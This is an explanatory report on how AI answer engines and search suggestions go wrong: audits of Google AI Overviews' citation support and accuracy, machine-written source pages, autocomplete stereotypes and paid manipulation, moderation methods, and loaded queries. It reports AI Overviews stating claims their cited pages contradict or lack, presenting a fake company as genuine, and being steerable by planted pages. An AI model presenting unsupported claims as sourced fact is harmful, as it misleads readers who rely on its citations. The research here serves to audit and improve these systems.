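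Xu and colleagues had a language model split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 single-fact claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its Overview cited. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's judgments and overturned two, both of which had been too favorable to the Overview.

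The true figure could still be lower. The researchers didn't read social media pages, and if those supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages also changed before the researchers could read them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because weather forecasts had changed.

These results count against the view that errors come only from a shortage of good pages. Trending subjects usually have plenty of coverage, and Xu and colleagues found little connection between how credible the sources were and how faithfully the Overview reported them, so better pages alone would not remove these errors. The 11% of claims that were unsupported is not an error rate, however, because most of those claims were missing from the sources rather than contradicted by them. Google's assurance fails most clearly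 for the 2.7% of claims that a cited page contradicted.

### From one claim to a whole answer

An 11% error rate per claim means that more than 11% of answers contain an error, because each Overview contained about 13 claims on average. The exact share depends on whether the errors cluster in the same answers.

If errors are independent, each claim has an 11% chance of lacking support regardless of the others. The chance that all 13 claims in an answer are supported is then 0.89^13, or about 22%, so about 78% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. If errors cluster completely, so that the claims in an answer are either all supported or all unsupported, only 11% of answers would contain unsupported claims.

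Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim, while the other 58.1% contained at least one unsupported claim. Errors clustered moderately, with about 2.5 unsupported claims in each affected answer. Fewer than 3% of all Overviews had support for less than half their claims. Most claims in a typical flawed answer are therefore supported, which makes the unsupported ones harder to notice.

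Direct contradictions are rarer. There were 2,609 of them across 7,491 Overviews, so at most 35% of the Overviews contained one.

### Oumi's accuracy test and Google's objections

Support and accuracy are separate questions. The New York Times commissioned the best-known test of accuracy from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, and published the results in April 2026. Oumi put 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions that each have one agreed answer, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that Overviews were right 85% of the time in the first round and 91% in the second, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

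Oumi also checked whether the cited sources supported the answers, using the 1,609 second-round answers whose cited text it could recover. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 39% of these answers were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims.

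Google said the study had "serious holes", in part because SimpleQA contains wrong answers, which would make some correct Overviews look mistaken. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Though small relative to overall accuracy, a three-point difference would be a third of the 9% error rate.

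Google also complained that people don't search for such questions. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this was "somewhat valid". OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its older models had got wrong, which made the test deliberately hard. The 9% may therefore well be too high an estimate for everyday factual queries. The figure is also weak evidence about open questions, which have no single right answer to check.

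A third objection was that Oumi used one AI to grade another. Oumi checked its grader by hand, but on a small sample that included just 25 accurate Overviews. Agnoli and colleagues later used an earlier, public version of the same tool and found it too strict. In most of its disagreements with human coders, the humans had judged that the page supported the statement.

The Times calculated that Google was producing tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or some 570 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview, a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If Overviews appeared as rarely as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the figure would be about seven million. Neither estimate is reliable, because trending searches and quiz questions are both unrepresentative of what people ask.

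### Why the audits disagree about support

Agnoli and colleagues found even less support than Oumi did. In September 2026, they asked Google 3,611 health questions from a collection OpenAI had built with doctors. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of them. After correcting for the grader's strictness, they estimated that 57% of the cited statements had support, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements.

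Answer engines from other companies have the same problem. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from five companies 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Of the 761,495 citations they checked, 30.6% misrepresented the linked page, usually because the page didn't contain the claim at all.

| Audit | Questions | What the auditors compared each claim with | Share that passed |
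|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages the Overview cited | 89% of claims |
| Seo and colleagues | Expert questions from Stack Exchange | The page linked to that sentence | 69% of citations |
| Webb | Short factual questions | The passages that the links highlighted, with page titles and addresses | 67% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | The pages cited for that statement | 57% of statements |

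Much of the disagreement probably comes from the third column. A claim is most likely to pass if any sentence on any cited page can support it. Under Oumi's rule, it fails if the evidence is one paragraph below the highlighted passage. The stricter tests better match what readers experience when they click the link next to a sentence to look for evidence.

Support for claims also varied with the type of question. The health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's circumstances, and support was weaker for the more complex ones. In the trending searches, 95% of health claims had support, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews. Any single rate of unsupported claims should therefore be reported with the type of question it covers.

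Agnoli and colleagues also had a model grade the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness, partly because the physicians had written the criteria with longer chatbot answers in mind. Most of the lost accuracy points were due to omissions. But for some questions, the physicians had named specific false or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one.

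Their most surprising result was that support and accuracy were unrelated. Overviews whose statements matched their sources scored no better on accuracy, and those with no links scored about as well as the rest. One explanation is that the model relies mainly on what it learned in training rather than on the linked pages. Another is that the pages are out of date or don't reflect medical consensus. In either case, a reader can't assume a health answer is more likely to be right because its sources support it.

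Seo and colleagues found that GPT-5 mostly cited suitable sources, such as official bodies, but misrepresented 42% of them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12%, but 30% of its citations were to unsuitable sources, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Models from the same company had similar results, which suggests that each company's search system matters more than the model. Companies have since released newer models, so the exact scores may be out of date.

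### When the source is also machine-written

A cited page can support a sentence in an answer even if another language model wrote the page. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and text could be extracted from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, classified about 16% of those as machine-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

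Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts known to be written by people, so the 16% is unlikely to include many human-written pages. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified 31% as human. If it missed pages at the same rate in the main study, the true share would be about 23%. However, some of those 105 articles may have had human authors, and nobody knows what the roughly 7,000 unread pages contained.

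Several machine-written pages can look like independent confirmation of a claim when they all derive from one error. Machine-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and ordinary search results contain them too. PPC Land reports on what the search consultant Lily Ray calls the "AI Slop Loop", in which an engine retrieves a false claim and repeats it, other sites publish the answer, and the engine then finds more pages that agree. Ray argues that these systems have no reliable way to tell a true claim from one that many pages repeat.

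The fictional oil storage business that nearly misled a reporter shows how such a loop can start. In 2026, while investigating the Texas businessman John Calce, ProPublica looked up Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company he had incorporated. Its supposed website described more than 850 employees, six hubs around the world and a team of executives whom the reporters couldn't trace. A language model had apparently written the site. The page's code contained a leftover message inviting its maker to request a missing feature "in your next prompt", and the domain led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

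Google's Overview then described the business as genuine. The reporters also searched for an industry award that the website claimed to have won, leaving the company's name out of the search. The Overview listed Brownsville among the award's "recent notable recipients". Someone checking the website's claims would have taken this for independent confirmation, although it almost certainly came from the same website. A list of links would have made the source easier to see.

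ProPublica's reporters phoned the listed numbers and found that all of them were dead. If they had printed the company's description without checking it, the next Overview could have cited ProPublica. Google replied that there might not be any high-quality information to find for uncommon searches like these. This supply view is partly right, since the void explains why Google found only this page, but it doesn't explain why the Overview stated the page's contents as fact. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. Nobody has established who made the site or why, and a lawyer for Calce's refinery company denied any connection with it.

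*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man posed as a professional American football player and, with an accomplice, took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Google's AI Overviews backed up the story.

### Rising accuracy, weaker support

Oumi's two rounds are good evidence that Overviews are getting more accurate. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% in about four months, which cut wrong answers by two fifths. Citations also support answers better than they did in the first answer engines, though how much better is uncertain. Martinez cites a 2023 study of four early engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Xu and colleagues found 89% support in 2026, but they studied a different product and counted claims instead of sentences.

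Oumi's results suggest that answers have recently become more accurate but less well supported by their sources. Oumi could recover answers and sources from both rounds for 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94% of these, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder gives those last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158 in Webb's breakdown. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%.

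The 14-point drop across 158 questions is probably more than chance, though the sample includes only questions whose sources Oumi could recover both times. A model with more knowledge from training would produce this pattern, because it would answer more questions correctly while relying less on the pages it cites. Longer answers would also lower the share with full support, because each answer would contain more claims that need support. Google released Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, so Oumi's figures no longer describe the current product. The more recent health audit also found weak support, but it used harder questions.

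Higher accuracy matters most to someone who just wants the date of a battle. People who need to check an answer before acting on it are worse off if the linked page doesn't contain the evidence, because they have to start a new search. They also may not see the same answer twice. When Xu and colleagues repeated a search on a later day and got another Overview, the text was identical in fewer than one case in a thousand.

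### The comparison with featured snippets

Google has compared Overviews to featured snippets, which can also lose vital context, as the seizure list did. But a snippet can't blend two sources or add a fact that its page lacks.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features on 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. Overviews appeared for 84% of the queries and snippets for 33%. When both appeared on the same page, they gave inconsistent information in 33% of cases. A parent who noticed the inconsistency would know that something was wrong or missing, but not which answer to trust.

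Snippets did slightly worse than AI Overviews on the other measures. They were relevant to the query 89% of the time, compared with 97% for Overviews, and linked more often to commercial sites. Only 7% of snippets and 11% of Overviews included a medical safeguard. Hu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which snippets led people to trust information too much, so this problem predates AI Overviews.

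Google's comparison is therefore reasonable for relevance and caution, but it is weaker for unsupported claims. A snippet's words appear on the page it links to, so a reader who doubts them can open that page and read them in context. An Overview can include a sentence that appears on none of its cited pages, and a reader may have to search eight or so pages to find that out.

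## Search suggestions, from autocomplete to follow-up questions

The errors discussed so far begin after someone asks a question, but search engines also influence the question itself through autocomplete. Answer engines have two similar features, follow-up suggestions and the hidden searches of query fan-out. Researchers have studied autocomplete for more than a decade but have hardly looked at the other two.

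### How autocomplete chooses what to show

Autocomplete draws its suggestions from a log of earlier searches. When someone types a few letters, the engine finds logged queries that begin the same way, and sometimes close variants. It ranks these by how likely the person is to want each one, drops any that its filters reject, and shows up to about ten of the rest. It repeats the process with every new letter.

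The simplest way to estimate how likely a query is uses its share of the logged queries with the same beginning:

share of a query = searches for that query ÷ searches for all queries that begin with the letters typed so far

Real engines also use language, location, recent trends and the person's own past searches. Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* that companies say little about how they filter suggestions, because the details would help people bypass the filters.

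Ranking suggestions by popularity has a weakness. Suppose that 1,000 people search for something beginning "are iguanas" in one month, and that the engine suggests the three most popular of those queries the next month.

| Query (invented figures) | Searches in month 1 | Shown in month 2? | Searches in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| are iguanas legal | 300 | Yes | 270 |
| are iguanas friendly | 260 | Yes | 234 |
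| are iguanas poisonous | 240 | Yes | 316 |
| are iguanas smart | 200 | No | 180 |

In the second month, another 1,000 people start typing the same words. 900 search for what they had in mind, in the same proportions as before, and 100 click "are iguanas poisonous" because it alarms them. That query's share rises from 24% to 31.6%, moving it from third place to first, although people were no more worried about iguanas than before. "Are iguanas smart" can't attract clicks from curious people because the engine doesn't show it.

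People may click a suggestion because it shocks or confuses them, but the engine counts the click as one more search and cannot detect that the suggestion was a mistake. *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions* (Hiemstra, 2020) calls this a destructive feedback loop. Publicity can speed up the loop. *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) describes how Germany's former first lady Bettina Wulff sued Google in 2012 over suggestions such as "escort", and how the news coverage led more people to search for and click on them.

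### Stereotypes and conspiracy theories in the search box

Baker and Potts (2013), in *Why do white people have thin lips?*, typed the beginnings of questions about 12 social groups into Google, such as "why are blacks", and collected 2,690 suggested questions. Cision's *Don't be Evil?* reports that "why do gay" brought up "men have high voices" and "men get aids". Baker (2013), in *In the press*, reports that male, black and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes. These results show which stereotypes Google would suggest, but not how many people saw them. A beginning like "why do gay" also makes a generalisation likely.

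The best-known case of a search suggestion leading to extremist material dates from 2016. Hiemstra, citing a Guardian article from that December, writes that Google suggested "did the Holocaust happen" and that the top result was a page on the neo-Nazi site Stormfront. The data void around that question helped Stormfront reach the top, and autocomplete made this worse by suggesting the question to people who might never have thought of it.

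Google also removed the suggestion "are Jews evil" that year. Hiemstra cites an analysis by Stephens-Davidowitz, who found that people asked this question about 10% less often in the 12 months after the removal than in the 12 months before. This is one of the few estimates of how a suggestion affects what people search for. If the removal caused the whole drop, the suggestion had prompted about one in ten of the earlier searches. But the comparison has no control query, so a change in the news or in people's attitudes could also explain some of the drop.

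Later audits suggest that companies fixed some of the worst cases. *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious* (2021) collected roughly 2,000 stereotypes about 274 social groups from Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo suggestions. By then, Google had switched off autocomplete for frequently targeted groups. None of the three engines suggested stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people, though gay people had been among the worst affected in 2013. Most of the offensive suggestions came from Yahoo.

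But the problem hasn't gone away. Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, found negative suggestions about every social group they tested on the two engines, though the engines differed in what they suppressed. YouTube's autocomplete has had much less attention than Google's. Ha, Kong and Jhaver (2025), in *Examining racial stereotypes in YouTube autocomplete suggestions*, looked at its suggestions about four racial groups and found stereotypes about appearance, ability and culture, among other things.

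Autocomplete can also spread conspiracy theories about current events. Houli, Radford and Singh (2021), in *COVID19 is_*, wrote a program that entered "coronavirus is", "corona virus is" and "COVID-19 is" into Google on 35 days between March and May 2020. The program collected the suggestions Google would show in each of 76 countries. The researchers classed 5,056 of 21,133 suggestions (24%) as related to conspiracy theories. The most common theme was that the virus was man-made.

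That 24% probably overstates the problem. Houli and colleagues counted suggestions by keyword, including "not bad", which expresses a mistaken opinion about the pandemic rather than a conspiracy theory. Without it, the share falls to 19%. Their three phrases also invite an assertion, unlike "coronavirus symptoms". Nor are the 76 countries independent tests, since 13 of them had exactly the same totals, which suggests that Google was using one list for all 13. The share was zero in Germany, Italy and Brazil. Houli and colleagues later ran a preliminary repeat and found no conspiracy theories in any country, so Google was evidently able to remove them once it tried.

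Haak and Schaer looked for a less obvious bias, a difference between the suggestions for female and male politicians. Ten suggestions about one politician can't reveal it, so in February 2022 they entered the names of 55 leading German politicians into Google, added each letter of the alphabet in turn, and then fed every suggestion back in as a new query, up to eight levels deep. This produced 21,407 suggestions, which they sorted into political, personal and location-related topics.

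Haak and Schaer found little bias. Women had slightly more political suggestions than men, whereas earlier studies of the first ten suggestions had found that women had fewer. Haak and Schaer think the first few suggestions may differ from those further down. Chance is another possible explanation, because they tested several characteristics against several topics and this result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

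### Suggestions for sale

Because autocomplete counts searches, people can influence it by searching. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, found a small industry that does this for money. They spent three months in 2017 collecting 114 million pairs of typed words and suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo. Their software first looked for suggestions that fitted the typed words poorly, since paid suggestions tend to name an obscure product, while genuine ones tend to add general words such as "reviews". It then ran searches for the roughly one million suspicious pairs and checked, among other things, whether the web had much about them, because faking thousands of searches costs less than filling the web with matching pages.

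The software flagged about 383,000 suggestions as manipulated, including 0.48% of those from Google. When the researchers checked 1,000 pairs by hand, about 95% of the ones it had flagged were in fact manipulated. The share of manipulated suggestions was highest for loans, at about 4%. On Google, manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones. Many of the manipulated ones only advertised a business, but at least a fifth promoted things such as gambling or malware. For example, people who typed "online backup free download" could see a suggestion for Strongvault, a program that installed unwanted advertising software. The 0.48% is a share of the suggestions collected, so it doesn't show how often people saw a manipulated one.

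The researchers also paid a company $370 a month to run a campaign. The company paid people around the United States to search Google for a chosen phrase and click through to the researchers' website. The site received only about five visits a day, yet within a month the phrase was first in the list of suggestions. Such a small campaign could probably not have changed the suggestions for a popular query. Hazen and colleagues, who include Golebiewski, point out that when people rarely type the beginning of a query, few other queries compete to complete it, so its suggestions are easy to manipulate. Autocomplete therefore has its own kind of data void, in which searches rather than pages are scarce.

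### Whether suggestions change beliefs

Most of this research counts the suggestions that appeared in the search box. It provides much less evidence about what people did next, and almost none about what they came to believe.

Several papers give reasons to expect search suggestions to affect what people believe. Hazen and colleagues cite the philosophers Miller and Record, who argue that suggestions change what people inquire into and which beliefs they form. According to Ha and colleagues, suggestions probably influence people's beliefs and curiosity in both the short and the long term. Houli and colleagues compare the process to contagion, in which merely seeing an idea can be enough to pass it on. None of them measured belief. Jhaver (2026), in *Users’ Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, writes that repeated exposure to skewed suggestions tends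 to shift attitudes, but the article reports interviews about moderation and gives no figures for this shift.

Baker is more cautious and writes that people who read these questions won't automatically absorb the stereotypes. Younger or uncritical users might, and those who already hold a stereotype may feel that the suggestion confirms it. Such confirmation would be hard to detect in a survey, because these people's answers would hardly change.

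A search company could measure how false suggestions affect people's beliefs by hiding a harmless one from a random half of users, then asking both groups about the subject a week later. It would need to record who clicked the suggestion, because those users also read the pages the search returned, and either the suggestion or the pages could have changed their minds.

### How search companies moderate suggestions

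Companies have reasons to remove offensive or defamatory suggestions even without proof that suggestions change beliefs. Hazen and colleagues describe how companies do this in two stages, first finding bad suggestions and then building systems to suppress them.

Companies find some harmful suggestions through users' reports and others through red teams, people they employ to try to make the system fail. Once they know of a few bad queries, they can look for others with the same structure, such as "why is [person] so", or others that lead people to click on similar pages. An engine can also check a suggestion's search results and reject a harmless-looking phrase if they include malware or violent extremism.

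The simplest way to suppress suggestions is a block list. A list of whole queries is fast and precise, but it misses the same insult in different words. A list of offensive words catches more, but blocking "scum" as an insult also blocks "what is pond scum". Templates combine a type of target with a type of insult, such as any person's name followed by "is" and a term of abuse. They work well for short, common queries but poorly for long or unusual ones. A machine-learning classifier trained on labelled examples catches more, but it also produces more false alarms.

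Removing one bad suggestion can let another take its place. Some engines therefore use an N-strike rule, which hides the whole list if the top suggestions include more than a set number of bad ones. When Hazen and colleagues wrote in 2020, neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

A filter can make mistakes even if everyone agrees on what is offensive. "Prince william trash" looks like an insult to the prince, but people who search for it probably want rubbish collection in Prince William County, Virginia. "Serial killer" followed by a name is defamatory unless the person is one. "Was woodrow wilson a racist" is a reasonable historical question, but the same question about a private citizen could do harm. "Girls should play softball" contains no offensive word, but may reinforce the idea that baseball is for boys. People also try to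 evade filters by misspelling insults in ways that readers still recognize but software may not detect.

Removing insults from search suggestions can skew the rest toward praise. Hazen and colleagues give the example of a divisive public figure whose suggestions include "is a liar", "is evil" and "is a moron". With these filtered out, the list might read "is right", "is awesome" and "is great", because the person's admirers also search. Readers could reasonably suspect the company of taking sides. Hazen and colleagues propose showing only neutral suggestions in such cases, though someone still has to decide which suggestions are neutral.

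Context makes problematic suggestions even harder to identify. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) varied what a user had typed, what the user wanted and which suggestions appeared, then asked people recruited online whether anything was wrong. Some suggestions were objectionable in themselves, and others only because of what the user had typed. For example, "why do teens commit suicide" is a legitimate query, but Hazen and colleagues question whether an engine should suggest it to somebody who has typed only "why do teens". Companies that label suggested queries without the words that prompted them will miss such cases.

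Hiemstra proposed replacing the query log instead of filtering it. Suggestions would come from the clickable text of links on web pages, so clicks on a suggestion could no longer raise its rank. Hiemstra tested both methods on 952 queries from 2006, scoring each by how high it ranked the query the person went on to make (1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on). The log scored slightly higher after one typed word (0.271 against 0.251), but link text scored higher after two (0.415 against 0.354). Hiemstra didn't measure whether link text produced less misinformation, and acknowledges that people can manipulate links too. In a data void, most of the link text might come from whoever created the void.

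### What users want

Jhaver interviewed 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should remove at least the plainly unacceptable suggestions, such as those that lead to illegal content, and many also wanted action against fake news and stereotypes. They expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. They found it hard to say which less obvious suggestions should be removed, but they clearly wanted a reporting button they could find, an explanation of what happened to their report, the source of each suggestion, and personal controls such as word filters.

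Users are less keen on removing search results. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) surveyed 398 American adults about misleading or offensive results. They gave the most support to informing users about such results and the least to removing them completely. The two studies asked different questions of different people, but it would make sense to treat results and suggestions differently. Users can still type a query that is no longer suggested, as Google points out when critics accuse it of censorship, but they may never know that a page exists if it is removed from the results.

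### Follow-up questions written by a model

Follow-up suggestions look like autocomplete but come from a different process. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a language model that writes new queries to suit the conversation instead of retrieving them from a fixed set, so it can suggest a query that nobody has ever searched for.

The purpose of suggestions has also changed. Houli and colleagues quote Google's public liaison for search, who said in 2018 that autocomplete is meant to help people complete a search they already intended, "not to suggest new types of searches". Follow-up suggestions often do suggest new types of searches. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), about a shopping assistant, includes instructions for a model to write three options for the user to click. If the user's intention is clear and specific, the model should broaden the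 conversation with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions". It should also write from the user's point of view, so that each suggestion reads like the user's own next thought.

*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how ByteDance trained a model to write follow-up suggestions for a chatbot. The company first gave the model a detailed prompt describing what to write and what to avoid, including factual errors. It then used people's clicks to train the model to write suggestions more like the ones they chose. Next, it trained a second model to predict which of two suggestions a person would prefer, and used that model's scores to reward the first model. The aim was to maximise the chance that the user would click at least one of three suggestions. In a live test, the click rate was 34% higher than with the earlier version.

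ByteDance's engineers discarded cases in which the chosen suggestion was at the top, because people tend to click whatever comes first. They also added other measures of quality so that the model couldn't score well by exploiting quirks in the click data. These steps give a better idea of which suggestions people prefer, but people may well prefer an alarming question to a useful one.

The feedback loop from autocomplete can therefore survive in another form. The system in *From Prompting to Alignment* (2025) trains on the previous 14 days of clicks to predict clicks on suggested queries. In the iguana example, clicks from curious people raised the rank of one query. Here, a model could learn from such clicks that questions about poison get clicked, and it might then write similar questions about other animals. That tendency would be harder to find and remove than a single query in a log.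 Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) still uses the click rate as its core metric, although it also checks whether the suggestions cover the different things a user might want.

It is also unclear how well follow-up suggestions match what people would have asked anyway. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) reports that more than 35% of the questions users asked a workplace assistant next had nothing to do with the earlier conversation, about 30% expanded on the topic and only 11% followed up on the answer itself. People looking things up for themselves may behave differently, but if they change the subject as often, suggestions based on the last answer could keep them on a topic longer than they intended.

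Almost all published research on follow-up suggestions is engineering work, often by the companies that make them. Baker and Potts audited Google's autocomplete suggestions in 2013, but no outsider appears to have done the same for answer engines, so there is no figure for how often follow-up suggestions are false, offensive or loaded.

The closest evidence comes from Pinterest, which recommends images and products. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of language models going wrong in this kind of system. Asked for fashion ideas for a 25-year-old stock trader, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended men's clothes, though nobody had mentioned the trader's sex. Asked to suggest searches related to "outfits for women 50+" without mentioning sensitive characteristics, it offered phrases such as "comfortable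 yet stylish footwear options", which avoided offence by ignoring what the user had asked for. These examples show what can happen but not how often, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Google has also added a feature that suggests further reading rather than follow-up questions. PPC Land reports that since May 2026 many of Google's AI answers have ended with a section called "explore new angles", which links to articles on other aspects of the subject. In one of Google's examples, somebody who asked how cities have added green space is shown a report on New York's High Line park. A link to a named article shows the user who is behind it, so on the lost-cues view it is a safer suggestion than another question for the same engine to answer.

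### Searches the user never sees

Query fan-out takes over more of autocomplete's role than follow-up suggestions do. Users can ignore an autocomplete suggestion, but an answer engine runs fan-out queries without their approval. Users don't see these queries, so the queries can't offend them or expose them to stereotypes. That removes much of the harm that Baker and Potts worried about, but the queries can still determine which pages the answer draws on.

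Herlihy and colleagues warn that a model may make unfounded assumptions about people when it expands or refines their queries. If a model assumes that a stock trader is a man and adds "men's" to a hidden search, the user sees only the results and may conclude that the web has nothing else. With autocomplete, the user would have seen the extra word in the search box and could have deleted it.

Hidden searches could also protect people. In the experiments by Aslett and colleagues, including the word "engineered" in a search about famine often brought up unreliable pages. An engine might avoid the data void the user's own words would have led to by rewriting the question in several neutral ways, but it might equally repeat the loaded phrase in every search. Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured which happens more often. Users can open an answer's links to see where it came from,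 but a list of the searches behind it would also show them what the engine had looked for and what it had left out.

### Which moderation methods still work

Hazen and colleagues noted in 2020 that related searches and suggested chat replies had many of the same problems as autocomplete. The methods they describe were designed for suggestions that many people see with the same wording. No published test seems to have compared the methods on both kinds of suggestion, so the right-hand column of this table is inferred from how each method works.

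| Method | Suggestions from a log | Suggestions written for one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| List of blocked words | Stops known insults, but also some harmless phrases | Works in the same way |
| List of blocked queries | Removes a reported suggestion for everybody | Seldom matches, because the wording keeps changing |
| Templates | Cover most short, common queries | Miss more, because the questions are longer and more varied |
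| Classifier | Catches new wordings, with more false alarms | Works if it also reads the conversation |
| N-strike rule | Hides all suggestions for a risky beginning | Can hide all suggestions after a risky exchange |
| Checking where a suggestion leads | Uses search results that the engine can inspect in advance | Needs a new search for each suggestion |

The biggest loss in moving from autocomplete to generated follow-up questions is the ability to fix a bad suggestion quickly. When a user reports an autocomplete suggestion, the company can block it within minutes and nobody will see it again. Blocking one follow-up question achieves little if the model can write the same thing in other words for the next person. A useful report would have to include the conversation, and the company would have to use it to retrain the model or its filter. Hazen and colleagues already recommended updating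 the detection system after each report, as well as blocking the query. With generated suggestions, companies have to rely mostly on that slower update.

Classifiers carry over better, but they need more than the suggestion as input. If an answer engine has just described bixonimania, the invented eye disease, as real, it could then suggest "How do doctors treat bixonimania?" The question contains nothing offensive, so a filter that checks only the question would let it through. Herlihy and colleagues found a similar weakness when they gave GPT-4o a picture of used syringes and told it to use a positive tone. It wrote a cheerful caption about keeping communities clean. They warn that automatic checks are less likely to catch such text if they check only the output. Olteanu and colleagues' point about context therefore matters even more for follow-up suggestions, because a whole conversation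 can change what a suggestion means.

An answer engine could catch the bixonimania question by searching for pages that answer a suggestion before offering it, and dropping the suggestion if it found few pages or if they all came from one source. This would require an extra search for each suggestion, most of which people never click. Users would lose very little if the check were too strict, because they could still ask the question themselves. For the same reason, hiding every follow-up suggestion on a sensitive subject does less harm than withholding an answer.

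Generating suggestions also makes it easier to offer neutral ones about a divisive politician. A search engine can offer them only if enough people have typed them, whereas a language model can write them on request. This supports the safeguards view, but the Pinterest examples show that a simple instruction can make a model leave out too much. The model dropped the user's age group when instructed to avoid sensitive characteristics, and it omitted the syringes when instructed to be positive.

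Manipulators can influence autocomplete by paying people to search for a phrase, because autocomplete counts searches. They would need another method for a model that writes suggestions from the conversation, because it doesn't count searches directly. They could plant a page, since the conversation includes the engine's last answer, which may repeat that page. If the seller of Ulvexa got a page into an answer about children's supplements, the next suggestion might be "Where can I buy Ulvexa?" That suggestion would be a search directive that the seller didn't have to post on a forum. The tests with planted pages recorded the answers but not the suggestions below them, so researchers could look for this effect by repeating those tests and saving both.

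Outside auditors would find follow-up suggestions harder to study than autocomplete, because they would need to hold many conversations and repeat each one to allow for random variation. Haak and Schaer's method could help. An auditor could start with a neutral question, click each follow-up suggestion, and continue for several steps. A second set of conversations could start from a loaded question on the same subject. The auditor could then compare the two sets to see whether the suggestions lead people back towards well-sourced material or further into the claim they started with.

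## Do loaded queries radicalise people?

Autocomplete can suggest a loaded question to someone who had never thought of it, but many people already have one in mind when they search. Some journalists, campaigners and researchers believe that such questions can draw people into extremist movements one search at a time. Someone picks up a phrase that a movement favours and looks it up. Few other sites use the phrase, so the movement's own pages rank well. The reader learns more of the movement's vocabulary from those pages and uses it in the next search. On this account, the reader's beliefs become more extreme along with the results, and a few people end up committing violence.

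In *Dylann Roof murdered nine people because of a lie about 'black-on-white crime'* (2018), the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors American hate groups, attributed Roof's beliefs at least partly to the effect of Google's search algorithm on "fragile minds".

Linking a search to a killing takes separate evidence of which pages the query brings up, whether people believe them, and whether that belief leads anyone to kill. An audit can establish only the first. Experiments can measure belief, but very few people with extreme beliefs go on to kill anyone, so a change in belief doesn't show that a search led to a killing.

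### What Dylann Roof's account can show

On 17 June 2015, 21-year-old Dylann Roof shot dead nine Black worshippers at a Bible study in Charleston, South Carolina. In an online manifesto, he traced his beliefs to the case of Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager killed by a neighbourhood watch volunteer in 2012. Roof read the Wikipedia article about Martin, decided that the volunteer was not at fault, and then typed "black on White crime" into Google. "I have never been the same since that day," he wrote. The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. He told FBI agents much the same story after his arrest.

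This is reasonable evidence of where Roof found some of his ideas. He named both the phrase and the site, and the claim that Black people were attacking white people recurs in his manifesto, his confession and what he said to his victims. But the manifesto and the confession come from the same person, so they can't corroborate each other. Roof also wanted people to think that facts had persuaded him. Before the trial, he objected to his lawyers' plan to present evidence that he was autistic, because it "discredits the reason why I did the crime". One of those lawyers, David Bruck, had a different motive for blaming the internet, which was to make Roof seem less responsible. He told the jury that all of Roof's motivation came from things he had seen there.

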